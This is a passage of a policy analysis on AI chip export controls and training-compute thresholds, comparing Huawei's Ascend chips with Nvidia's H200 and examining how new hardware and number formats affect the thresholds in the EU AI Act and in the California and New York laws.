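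Whether foreign dies should count depends on the purpose of the comparison. A 910C with Taiwanese dies is as useful to its owner as one with Chinese dies, so an estimate of China's existing computing power should include it. An estimate of what China can make in future should leave it out, because the controls are meant to stop Huawei from getting more Taiwanese dies.

### Huawei's newer chips

In September 2025, Huawei published a plan to release the Ascend 950PR in early 2026, the 950DT at the end of that year, the 960 in late 2027 and the 970 in late 2028. McGuire notes that both versions of the 950 have a lower TPP than the 910C. He suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make advanced chips, and that TSMC may have made most or all of the older Ascends. In his ChinaTalk interview, he mentioned a more innocent explanation, that Huawei may have switched from two dies per chip to one.

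Tom's Hardware places the 950PR's performance between the H100's and the H200's and repeats an estimate that it is 2.8 times as fast as the H20. These claims can't both describe arithmetic speed, because the H100 and H200 have the same TPP, 6.7 times the H20's, while 2.8 times the H20's TPP would be only about 6,600. Tom's Hardware cautions that nobody can verify the 2.8 figure, because the H20 has no native 4-bit arithmetic. It also reports that the 950PR trails the H200 in computing performance and memory bandwidth.

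The H200 was therefore still ahead of the 950PR a year after the decision. According to Reuters, the investment firm Bernstein expects the Ascend 960 to roughly match the H200's computing power. The 960's links would run at 2,200 gigabytes per second, compared with the H200's 900, so Huawei's advantage in large systems could grow.

McGuire compares Huawei with the best American chips instead. He put Nvidia's lead at about five times in late 2025 and expected it to reach 17 times by the second half of 2027. The fivefold lead matches the GB300's TPP of 60,000, which comes from 4-bit arithmetic. In 8-bit arithmetic, the GB300 is only 3.3 times ahead of the 910C. His figures are a good reason to keep Blackwell out of China if the aim is the largest possible lead, but they don't measure how much a buyer gains from an H200.

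### A limit of 110 per cent

With the 910C as the reference, the SCALE Act's ceiling of 110 per cent would limit TPP to 13,235 and memory bandwidth to 3,520 gigabytes per second. The table gives each American chip's figures as a percentage of the 910C's.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | Result with a separate limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 20 | 125 | fails on memory bandwidth |
| H100 | 132 | 105 | fails on TPP |
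| H200 | 132 | 150 | fails on both |
| MI325X | 174 | 188 | fails on both |

The H200 fails by a wide margin. For it to pass, the 910C would need 20 per cent more TPP and 36 per cent more memory bandwidth. Sources for the 910C's TPP differ by less than 1 per cent, which is too little to change the result. The H200 would still fail if the two measures were averaged, but the H20 would pass, at 72 per cent. If each measure has its own limit, the bill's third measure, interconnect bandwidth, could only add another reason to refuse a chip.

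The bill's phrase "memory capacity bandwidth" is unclear. If officials read it as capacity, the limit would be 140.8 gigabytes. The H20 would then pass on both measures, and the H200, with 141 gigabytes, would fail by 0.2. Nvidia could get the H200 under the memory limit by disabling a little memory, but the chip would still fail on TPP.

A version of the H100 that ran about 17 per cent slower would meet the limits for TPP and memory bandwidth. Nvidia has made such cut-down chips for China several times, so the bill would probably lead it to make a new product rather than sell an existing one.

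All of this assumes that the 910C qualifies as a reference, which is doubtful. If demand is 2 million chips, Huawei would have to make 500,000 910Cs a year with Chinese dies to meet the bill's production test. Even if Huawei made the 600,000 that Bloomberg forecasts for 2026, at least five-sixths would need Chinese dies, and ChinaTalk reports that much of current production still uses stockpiled TSMC dies. If Huawei finished 400,000 in 2025, as McGuire's middle scenario assumes, and all of them used TSMC dies, the stockpile would still have enough dies for up to 650,000 more.

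If no chip qualified, the bill's policy of denial would block the H20 as well as the H200. If the 950PR qualified instead of the 910C, its lower TPP would set a stricter limit. The H200 fails in each of these cases, so an official applying the bill in 2026 could reject it without settling where Huawei's dies came from. That result could change once Huawei makes the Ascend 960 in large numbers, probably in 2028.

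### Sales up to December 2026

The sales needed Beijing's permission, and Beijing was less enthusiastic than Washington expected. Within a week of the announcement, White House adviser David Sacks, who had backed the sales as a way to challenge Huawei in China, said China was rejecting the chips, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not delivered any (Khaleej Times, *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms*, 2026). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

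Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips to China in the three months to late October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* reports that the company gave no reason. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that several large Chinese internet companies had by then received about 10,000 H200s each. It also says around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending permission to enter the mainland.

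This outcome is awkward for both sides of the American debate. The administration expected the H200 to win Chinese customers back from Huawei, but in May Huang told CNBC that Nvidia had conceded the market to Huawei and other local companies, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Expects Zero Revenue From China* (2026). McGuire had said that China was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips. But Beijing kept most H200s out for a year after Washington approved them, which looks more like protecting domestic producers, unless it was holding out for Blackwell.

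Chinese companies ordered more than 2 million H200s, so Beijing's reluctance to approve imports doesn't show that the chip lacks value to Chinese developers. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong match about 790,000 of Huawei's 910Cs in arithmetic performance and 900,000 in memory bandwidth. Both figures exceed either independent forecast of Huawei's 910C production for all of 2026, and Chinese officials could add these H200s to the country's supply by approving the imports.

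## What new hardware does to training-compute thresholds

A training-compute threshold depends on how many operations a developer has performed, whereas limits on chips and data centres depend on how fast the hardware can work. A training run that takes 7 × 10^24 operations on H100s therefore also takes 7 × 10^24 on H200s or Huawei's 910Cs. A faster chip lets the developer reach that total sooner and usually for less money.

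The table shows how long 3,500 chips would need to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act, and 10^26, the threshold in California and New York. The calculation assumes that the chips achieve 40 per cent of their dense peak rate in each format.

| Chip and number format | Peak rate (trillion/s) | Days to 10^25 | Days to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989.5 | 84 | 835 |
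| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 42 | 418 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2,250 | 37 | 367 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4,500 | 18 | 184 |
| B300, 4-bit | 13,500 | 6 | 61 |

The last row is optimistic because few developers can yet train in 4-bit formats, and utilisation tends to fall when arithmetic gets faster but memory and links don't.

### Two ways to estimate the total

The first method starts from the model. For each token of training data, the chips perform about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct the weights. For a standard dense model, which uses all its weights for every token, this gives:

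training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models under the AI Act include a formula that estimates training compute, in operations, as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the numbers set during training, and nearly all of them are weights. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train.

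The formula leaves out the computation for comparing tokens with one another, but that rarely matters much. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B with the simple formula and 4.06 × 10^25 with a detailed calculation. The gap would be larger for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

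A mistake about the number of parameters is more serious. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights active for each token count toward training compute. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the 37 billion active weights gives a total of 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold, while using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

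The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × time in seconds × peak rate per chip × utilisation

Chip specifications enter only here. Suppose a developer trains a model in the 16-bit BF16 format on 3,500 H100s for 60 days, at 40 per cent utilisation:

3,500 × 5,184,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 7.2 × 10^24

The run is below 10^25. But if an analyst takes the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion from the data sheet instead, the result is 1.4 × 10^25, and the model appears to fall under the stricter European duties. Using the sparse 16-bit rate leads to the same error, because it is also 1,979 trillion.

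The peak rate and the utilisation have to refer to the same format. These H100s perform about 396 trillion operations per second, which is 40 per cent of the 16-bit peak or 20 per cent of the 8-bit peak. Either pair gives the right total. The error comes from combining the 8-bit peak with a utilisation figure from 16-bit training.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how large this error can be. DeepSeek trained it mostly in an 8-bit format and reported 2.66 million H800 chip-hours for the main run, which implies that the chips averaged about 17 per cent of their 8-bit peak. An outsider who assumed the usual 40 per cent would estimate 7.6 × 10^24 operations, more than twice the figure from the first method.

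Erben and colleagues specify that the peak rate must match the number format used in training. The Commission's guidelines refer only to the hardware's "peak theoretical performance". In its H100 example, the Commission uses 989 trillion operations per second, the dense 16-bit rate, without explaining the choice. A provider who follows the formula but not the example could easily use the wrong rate.

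### Checking one estimate against the other

If the run in the example trained a dense model with 70 billion parameters on 17.1 trillion tokens, the first method also gives 7.2 × 10^24, without using any information about the chips. An official who had used the 8-bit peak would see the two estimates differ by a factor of two and could look for the cause.

Erben and colleagues recommend that providers report both estimates, but their suggested test for false reports is too loose to catch this mistake, because they would treat only a gap of more than ten times as evidence of non-compliance. Among 23 models for which they could compare the methods, the estimates differed by about 1.4 times on average. A factor of two is therefore not alarming in itself, but it is enough to change the result near a threshold.

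They also suggest averaging the two estimates, using the geometric mean in one passage and the harmonic mean in another. For 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.44 × 10^25, the geometric mean is just over 10^25 and the harmonic mean is just under it. If the gap comes from an error in the peak rate, the official should correct the error rather than average the estimates.

Other conventions can double or halve the total. Some tools for counting operations treat a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* counts them as two, as chip makers do in their peak rates. A developer whose true total is 1.4 × 10^25 operations could therefore report 7 × 10^24 in good faith.

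The Commission lets providers choose either method if, in their best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A reported 7.2 × 10^24 then implies a true figure between about 5 × 10^24 and 9.3 × 10^24, which is under the threshold. If the estimate is above 7.7 × 10^24, the true figure could be over the threshold. The range is much wider for an outsider who doesn't know the utilisation. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 per cent as typical for language models, which would put the example run anywhere from 3.6 × 10^24 to 1.1 × 10^25.

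### Should a 4-bit operation count as much as a 16-bit one?

In its official guidance, the Commission tells providers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, recommends the same in its brief *Measuring Training Compute* because it considers the number of operations the main driver of what a model can do. Erben and colleagues add that a model trained in 32-bit precision performs only marginally better than one trained with the same number of operations in 16-bit precision.

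If the thresholds weighted operations by bit length, as TPP does, 10^25 operations in a 4-bit format would count as 2.5 × 10^24 in 16-bit terms. The argument for this weighting is that it would more closely track the hardware a developer has used, because shorter operations need less silicon and energy.

A training-compute threshold is meant to identify capable models. If a model trained with 10^25 4-bit operations is about as capable as one trained with 10^25 16-bit operations, the two should have the same legal status, even if the first needed much less hardware. If the 4-bit format instead wasted a tenth of the operations, counting 4-bit and 16-bit operations equally would overstate the useful total by about 11 per cent, while weighting them by bit length would understate it by more than a factor of three.

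The evidence is good for 16-bit formats but limited for 4-bit ones. Nvidia's successful 4-bit test used a far smaller model than those the thresholds are meant to cover. Equal counting is therefore the better rule for now, and a regulator should review it once developers have trained several large models in 4-bit formats.

Erben and colleagues don't apply their own rule consistently. For BitNet, an experimental design with 1-bit weights, they suggest that the factor of 6 in the first formula could fall to 0.16, because each operation takes 38 times less energy than in 16-bit arithmetic. But using less energy per operation makes training less expensive without reducing the number of operations, which is what the factor counts. BitNet replaces multiplications with additions, so even if all the multiplications disappeared, about half the operations would remain and the factor would be about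 3. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 17.1 trillion tokens would then count as 3.6 × 10^24 operations, compared with 1.9 × 10^23 using a factor of 0.16.

A smaller problem is that the European threshold refers to "floating point operations", whereas California's law also covers integer operations. Read literally, the European text would exclude integer operations. Huawei's 910C reaches its peak 8-bit speed only with integers. The Frontier Model Forum would count both kinds of operation, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* records integer operations for older models that used them. The Commission could resolve the ambiguity by adding a sentence to its guidelines.

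Many training runs use more than one format. The simplest approach is to calculate each phase separately. If the developer in the example switched to 8-bit numbers for the last 15 of the 60 days and kept utilisation at 40 per cent, the total would be 9 × 10^24. When chips use several formats at the same time and nobody can separate the work by format, Erben and colleagues would use the peak rate of the shortest format, which they accept may overestimate the total. Here it would give 1.4 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

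Switching number formats can also create a legal duty partway through training. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. A developer that planned 60 days of 16-bit training but then found that 8-bit training worked could pass the threshold without using more chips or time.

### Memory and inference chips in the count

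Hardware could change the operation count for a given training run in one situation. When chips are short of memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the total from about 6 operations per parameter per token to about 8. If those extra operations counted toward the threshold, training the same model on chips with little memory would produce a total about a third higher.

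The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude such recomputation because it adds nothing to the model's abilities. The first method leaves it out automatically. Whether the second does depends on how the developer measures utilisation. If the 40 per cent utilisation in the H100 example included both useful and repeated operations, with full recomputation, the useful operations alone would use 30 per cent of the chips' peak, and the total would be 5.4 × 10^24 operations.

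A model's training-compute total can also include work done on chips that never trained it. The Commission counts the operations used to generate training data that isn't publicly accessible, including data the developer later discards. Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters generates ten trillion tokens, and the developer keeps the best trillion to train a model of the same size. Generating the ten trillion tokens takes 1.4 × 10^24 operations and training on the trillion kept takes 4.2 × 10^23, so more than three-quarters of the total comes from inference. The developer could run that inference on H20s or other chips that perform relatively few operations per second.

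An official estimating this part from hardware would need a separate utilisation figure. Even Nvidia's record result for DeepSeek-R1 reached only about 4 per cent of the chips' peak 4-bit speed, so assuming the 40 per cent typical of training could overstate the number of operations tenfold.

Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate data that other developers could reuse, since nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, list synthetic data generation among the activities to count. Their approach is easier to check, but the Commission's is closer to the law and prevents a developer from staying under the threshold by moving much of the work into data generation.

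### The lines in Europe, California and New York

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

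A model above the threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its provider may argue that it does not. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning by the developer, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. This revenue test limits the effect of cheaper hardware, because a small company that reaches 10^26 on a modest budget still avoids those duties. The European threshold has no revenue test.

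The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the computing had also cost more than $100 million. As hardware became cheaper, models trained with the same number of operations would have fallen outside the law. Later amendments replaced the cost test with one based on revenue.

President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 training operations for models and another of 10^20 operations per second for clusters. Because the cluster threshold was a rate, faster chips directly reduced the number needed to reach it. The table shows how many of each chip would reach it at peak speed.

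| Chip and number format | Chips needed for 10^20 operations per second |
|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 101,062 |
| H100, 8-bit | 50,531 |
| B200, 8-bit | 22,223 |
| B300, 4-bit | 7,408 |

At 40 per cent utilisation, any of these clusters would reach 10^25 operations in about three days and 10^26 in 29 days. The government could therefore use the cluster threshold to learn early who could train a model above the model threshold. But a reporting duty that covered only the very largest sites in 2023 would now cover a site with fewer than 7,500 chips if 4-bit operations counted.

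### What it costs to reach a threshold

IFP's median rental price for a B200 in late 2025 was about $4.43 an hour. At 40 per cent utilisation in a 16-bit format, a B200 performs 3.24 × 10^18 operations an hour. Reaching 10^25 operations takes about 3.1 million chip-hours and costs $13.7 million, and reaching 10^26 costs ten times as much.

An analyst can estimate how that cost has changed by applying a long-run trend. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Epoch AI in which performance per dollar improves by around 30 per cent a year. At that rate, the cost of a fixed number of operations falls by 23 per cent a year and halves in a little over two and a half years. The table starts in August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force. The second row uses actual rental prices, and the other rows are extrapolated from those prices using the trend.

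| Date and number format | Cost of 10^25 | Cost of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024, 16-bit | $19 million | $194 million |
| December 2025, 16-bit | $14 million | $137 million |
| December 2026, 16-bit | $11 million | $105 million |
| December 2026, 8-bit | $5 million | $53 million |

On this estimate, the cost of reaching either threshold fell by almost half between August 2024 and December 2026. A developer who also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit training would have saved about 73 per cent in total. The switch lowers the cost as much as two and a half years of the general trend does, but only if the developer can keep utilisation the same. DeepSeek-V3's utilisation of 17 per cent suggests this is difficult.

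These figures are rough. They cover only one final training run, not staff, failed experiments or earlier versions. Rental prices can also rise when chips are scarce, and a newer chip isn't always cheaper to use. An H100 rented at $1.95 an hour would match the B200's cost for the same 16-bit work, so below that price, the H100 is the cheaper way to reach the threshold.

Lower costs matter most at the lowest threshold in the European rules. The Commission treats 10^23 operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation. At the December 2025 prices, that much computation costs about $137,000 (128 B200s for ten days), which a university or a small company can afford.

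### When hardware justifies changing the European line

Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". It lists "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as examples of developments that could require this. The Commission would amend the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that the European Parliament or the member states can block.

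New hardware has not changed the EU AI Act's training-compute threshold so far. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still lists 10^25 floating-point operations. An amending regulation that entered into force that day postponed the duties for high-risk systems, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that it didn't suspend or defer those for general-purpose models.

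The two examples in Article 51(3), better algorithms and better hardware, can justify opposite changes to the threshold. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which is a reason to lower the threshold. If the aim is to cover only the most advanced models, better hardware is a reason to raise it, because more developers can reach the same number of operations.

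Erben and colleagues propose raising the training-compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. They argue that 10^25 covers too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that regulators can't examine them all properly. The number of models affected is very uncertain, with their projections for models above 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 ranging from 25 to about 2,000.

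Hardware efficiency alone would not support such a large change. If efficiency improves by 30 per cent a year, the cost of an operation takes almost nine years to fall tenfold, so a threshold that only kept pace with hardware prices would rise from 10^25 in 2024 to 10^26 in 2033. The compute used to train the largest models has been growing four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold in about a year and a half, mainly because developers use more chips. The case for 10^26 therefore rests much more on how much developers spend and how many models regulators can examine than on better chips.

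A fixed budget gives a clearer test of whether new hardware justifies changing the threshold. On the estimates above, $10 million bought about 5 × 10^24 operations in August 2024. In December 2026 it buys about 10^25 in a 16-bit format and almost 2 × 10^25 in an 8-bit one. If the Commission found that many developers with budgets of this size were just above the threshold, and that their models were clearly weaker than the leading ones, it would have good evidence that hardware had made the threshold too low. The announcement of a chip with a higher TPP would not be enough, particularly if the gain came from a 4-bit format that developers weren't using for training.

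The Commission would need a way to tell which models are clearly weaker. Another study in the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes combining results from many benchmarks into a few capability scores. Officials could use these scores to check whether models just above 10^25 are still nearly as capable as the leading ones.

They would also have to decide what the threshold is for, which Erben and colleagues do not settle. A model that costs $10 million in 2026 may be far behind the leading models but as capable as the best models of 2024. If the threshold is meant to identify the leading models, such a model should fall below it, but if it is meant to cover every model with a given level of ability, the threshold should be lowered regardless of hardware prices. The wording of the Act favours the first reading, because it defines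 high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the thresholds in current laws are short-sighted and likely to fail. She says the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed number can't identify dangerous models for long. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as the most suitable metric currently available for choosing which models to examine more closely. It correlates with capabilities and risks, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can verify it.

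The two positions are closer than they sound, because Heim and Koessler treat the threshold as a first filter rather than a measure of risk. The Frontier Model Forum similarly calls compute a useful proxy until capability-based measures are ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep compute as the trigger because capability tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for, but they would use those tests to decide when the threshold needs to change.

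Cheaper chips partly support Hooker's objection to fixed thresholds. They let more developers exceed the threshold without changing what 10^25 operations can produce, and a regulator can correct for that by raising the threshold. Better algorithms are a harder problem for defenders of thresholds because they change what a given number of operations can produce.

Chips built for inference cause a different difficulty, because none of these thresholds count the operations that models use to reason at length after release. If DeepSeek-V3 wrote ten billion answers of 10,000 tokens each, it would perform at least 7.4 × 10^24 operations, more than twice as many as in its main training run. Faster memory and designs such as Groq's make long reasoning quicker and cheaper, so two models with the same training compute can differ more in what they achieve. Erben and colleagues, who include Heim, now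 accept that the link between compute in the main training run and capabilities has weakened for this and other reasons. They still consider compute the best proxy available before a model's release.

New hardware also weakens the claim that outsiders can verify a model's total training compute. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* reports that the format is unknown for many prominent recent models, and that early adopters of new formats tend to be among the largest models of their year. If an outsider doesn't know whether a developer used 8 or 16 bits on an H100, the estimate could be off by a factor of two. On a B300, the 4-bit peak is six times the 16-bit one. An outsider who knew that a company had run 10,000 B300s for 60 days at 40 per cent of their peak would calculate 4.7 × 10^25 operations in a 16-bit format and 2.8 × 10^26 in a 4-bit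 one. The California and New York thresholds fall between those two figures.

*Flop around and find out*, which tries to estimate operations independently on a machine with two older Nvidia GPUs, points out that current thresholds rely entirely on developers' own reports. Independent estimates would matter most in an agreement between rival countries, which couldn't assume that developers report honestly. A domestic regulator can reduce the uncertainty more simply by requiring developers to report the number format and utilisation for each phase of training, along with the number of active parameters and training tokens. It could then check the hardware estimate against one based on parameters and tokens, which doesn't depend on the chip.

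## Keeping the rule accurate as chips change

Even a well-chosen limit on chip performance can become wrong within a few years. Ordinary products may improve until they exceed it, or a manufacturer may design a very useful product that stays just below it. Both have happened to American limits. Ordinary computers repeatedly exceeded the supercomputer limits of the 1990s and 2000s, and since 2022 Nvidia has designed at least three chips to fit under the limits on AI hardware.

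### The supercomputer limits

In the 1990s, American officials controlled exports of powerful computers by composite theoretical performance (CTP), an estimate of a whole machine's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From January 1996, exporters could sell most computers of up to 2,000 MTOPS without a licence, according to May 2000 testimony, reproduced by LexisNexis, from Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office).

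Officials then had to keep raising the limit. In March 2000, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) allowed up to 33,000 MTOPS for one group of countries, citing "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry". In January 2002, the President announced an increase from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS for countries such as China, India and Russia, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). A rise from 2,000 to 190,000 in six years is a doubling about every 11 months, although the two limits didn't apply to exactly the same countries and buyers.

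Raising the threshold kept ordinary computers out of the controls but didn't correct the measure. In *Export Controls* (1998), GAO had pointed out that a machine's MTOPS didn't show how well it would run a particular application. In *Export Controls* (2000), GAO went further and called the whole system ineffective. The limits applied to individual machines, so a country could link many uncontrolled computers to get more performance than the limits allowed for one machine. In testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, GAO called MTOPS "outdated and invalid" even for single machines and recommended that a panel of experts examine the alternatives.

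Others thought hardware limits would no longer work. Nextgov's *Export limits may shift to software* (2001) describes a report that advised the government to protect its specialised national security software instead. That advice made sense when anyone could buy and link ordinary computers. It applies less well to AI chips, because very few companies can make them.

In 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced the government's formula with adjusted peak performance (APP). Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, had agreed on APP four months earlier. According to GAO's *Export Controls and High Performance Computers*, the President told Congress that APP was easier to calculate and better at separating special-order supercomputers from systems that anyone could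 buy.

APP would be a poor guide to AI chips today. It counts operations on 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, while AI uses much shorter ones. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that AMD's best chip of 2025 was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's best at 64-bit arithmetic but only 12 per cent faster at 16-bit. Nvidia's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, so APP would rank the H100 above the newer B300. Updating the threshold can't correct this error, because manufacturers have changed what they build chips to do.

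### The A800, the H800 and the H20

BIS first controlled AI chips in October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China only if it had both a TPP (as the measure is now called) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The table shows how that rule and the next one applied to five Nvidia chips.

| Chip | TPP | Links (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
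|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | licence | licence |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | licence | licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | no licence | licence |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | no licence | licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | no licence | no licence |

The rule covered only chips that reached both the arithmetic limit and the link-speed limit, so Nvidia needed to reduce only one figure. It slowed the links on the A100 and H100 and sold the results as the A800 and H800. Slowing the arithmetic instead would have required a cut of 4 per cent for the A100 and 70 per cent for the H100.

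The 2022 rule did not account for how much work a chip with slower links can still do. If a model fits in one chip's memory, an H800 runs it as fast as an H100. The links matter when several chips share a calculation. In the earlier example of a 10,000-token prompt, eight H800s that split every layer of the model would take about 0.32 seconds, compared with 0.19 for eight H100s. But developers can divide the work so that the chips exchange less data. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite reports that DeepSeek did this to train its models on a few thousand H800s.

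In October 2023, BIS dropped the condition on link speed and added one on performance density. A TPP of 4,800 alone was now enough to require a licence, so the rule covered the A800 and the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold, and a performance density of 2.9, under the 3.2 threshold. Because link speed no longer mattered under the rule, Nvidia could give the H20 links more than twice as fast as the H800's. Nvidia also increased the memory bandwidth, which neither version of the rule had limited.

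BIS controlled fast memory in 2024, but only when it was sold separately. Del Sozzo and colleagues explain that a stack of high-bandwidth memory is covered if it delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, unless a manufacturer has already packaged it with a processor. A Chinese company could therefore buy an H20 chip but not the same memory separately.

The government restricted the H20 in April 2025 by limiting bandwidth. It took 12 months to close the gap in its rules that had allowed the A800 and H800, and 18 months to close the one that had allowed the H20.

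### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Del Sozzo and colleagues measured how quickly Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have improved by fitting a constant yearly growth rate to each peak specification across 102 models released between 2007 and 2025. If the natural logarithm of a specification rises by β each year, the specification grows by e^β − 1 a year and doubles every ln 2 ÷ β years.

One study found that dense 16-bit arithmetic performance grew by 62 per cent a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Memory bandwidth grew by 23 per cent a year, doubling every 3.41 years, and memory capacity doubled every 3.29 years. Among only the best chips of each year, arithmetic performance doubled every 1.32 years and memory bandwidth every 2.68 years.

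These rates may not continue. Nvidia's early GPUs had no 16-bit circuits, so the researchers used those chips' 32-bit speeds. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and special circuits for matrix arithmetic in 2017, which together raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. The trend includes that one-time jump. Del Sozzo and colleagues report that Epoch AI, which included chips from more makers and treated the matrix circuits separately, found growth of only 36 per cent a year, or a doubling about every 2.3 years.

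On the faster trend, the typical chip does 2.6 times as much arithmetic after two years but has 1.5 times the memory bandwidth. An agency therefore needs a separate growth estimate for each measure. If it raised every limit in a rule by the same percentage, the arithmetic limit would become steadily stricter relative to new chips, or the memory limit steadily looser.

The same study estimates how far behind the controls could leave a country that depends on American chips. It divides the highest TPP of any Nvidia GPU on sale in the United States by the highest TPP that Nvidia could export. The top American chip is the B300, which the study puts at 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second, or a TPP of 56,000. Under the rules in force in 2025, the top exportable chip was the H20, with a TPP of 2,368, so the gap was about 23.6 times. Allowing sales of the H200, which has a TPP of 15,832,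 cuts the gap to 3.54 times. The gap under the October 2022 rule was also 3.54 times, because the H800 has the same TPP as the H200.

The change looks much smaller by other measures. The last row gives the study's own figures, and the two rows above it use specifications from earlier comparisons.

| Measure | B300 relative to H20 | B300 relative to H200 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 23.6 | 3.54 |
| Dense 8-bit arithmetic | 15.2 | 2.3 |
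| Memory bandwidth | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| TPP per dollar | 5.16 | 2.57 |

A buyer who mainly wants to generate answers for a few users at a time was never 23.6 times behind, and gains only 20 per cent in memory bandwidth by moving from the H20 to the H200. The study also leaves out AMD's MI325X, which would cut the gap in TPP to 2.7, and the number of chips the buyer can get. The figures of 23.6 and 3.54 therefore summarise well what the rules allowed in TPP, but not how far behind Chinese developers were.

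### Ways to revise a limit

**Scheduled review** means officials look at the number on set dates, as the SCALE Act's rolling threshold would require every year. At 62 per cent annual growth, a limit that was right at one yearly review would be too low by a factor of 1.6 at the next. The schedule gives manufacturers a date to plan around, but the review can take a long time, especially if several bodies have to agree. Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* reports that the Wassenaar countries agreed to raise the APP limit in December 2009, and that the President sent Congress the required report in February 2011, 14 months later.

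**Automatic adjustment** avoids that delay by putting a formula in the rule. Suppose BIS had written in 2022 that the TPP limit of 4,800 would rise every October in line with chips' 16-bit arithmetic performance. By October 2026, the limit would have reached about 33,300 on Del Sozzo and colleagues' trend and about 16,400 on Epoch AI's. The H200 would be below both limits, but the MI325X would be below only the higher one. Officials would therefore still have to choose between the trends, but earlier and with less information. A rising limit was also reasonable for supercomputers, because officials wanted to leave ordinary machines alone, but it contradicts a policy of holding China at a fixed level.

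**Agency discretion** is the quickest method, and the only one of these that has responded to a particular product. BIS rewrote its 2022 rule within a year and issued its November 2026 rule on data centres before the public had commented. But an agency can loosen a limit just as quickly, as BIS did for the H200, and its reasons may be weak. When the President raised the supercomputer limit in 2002, the official justification focused on how easily buyers could get such machines, and GAO called for a more thorough analysis. Lawmakers can require an agency to act on certain grounds, as Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act does for the training-compute threshold.

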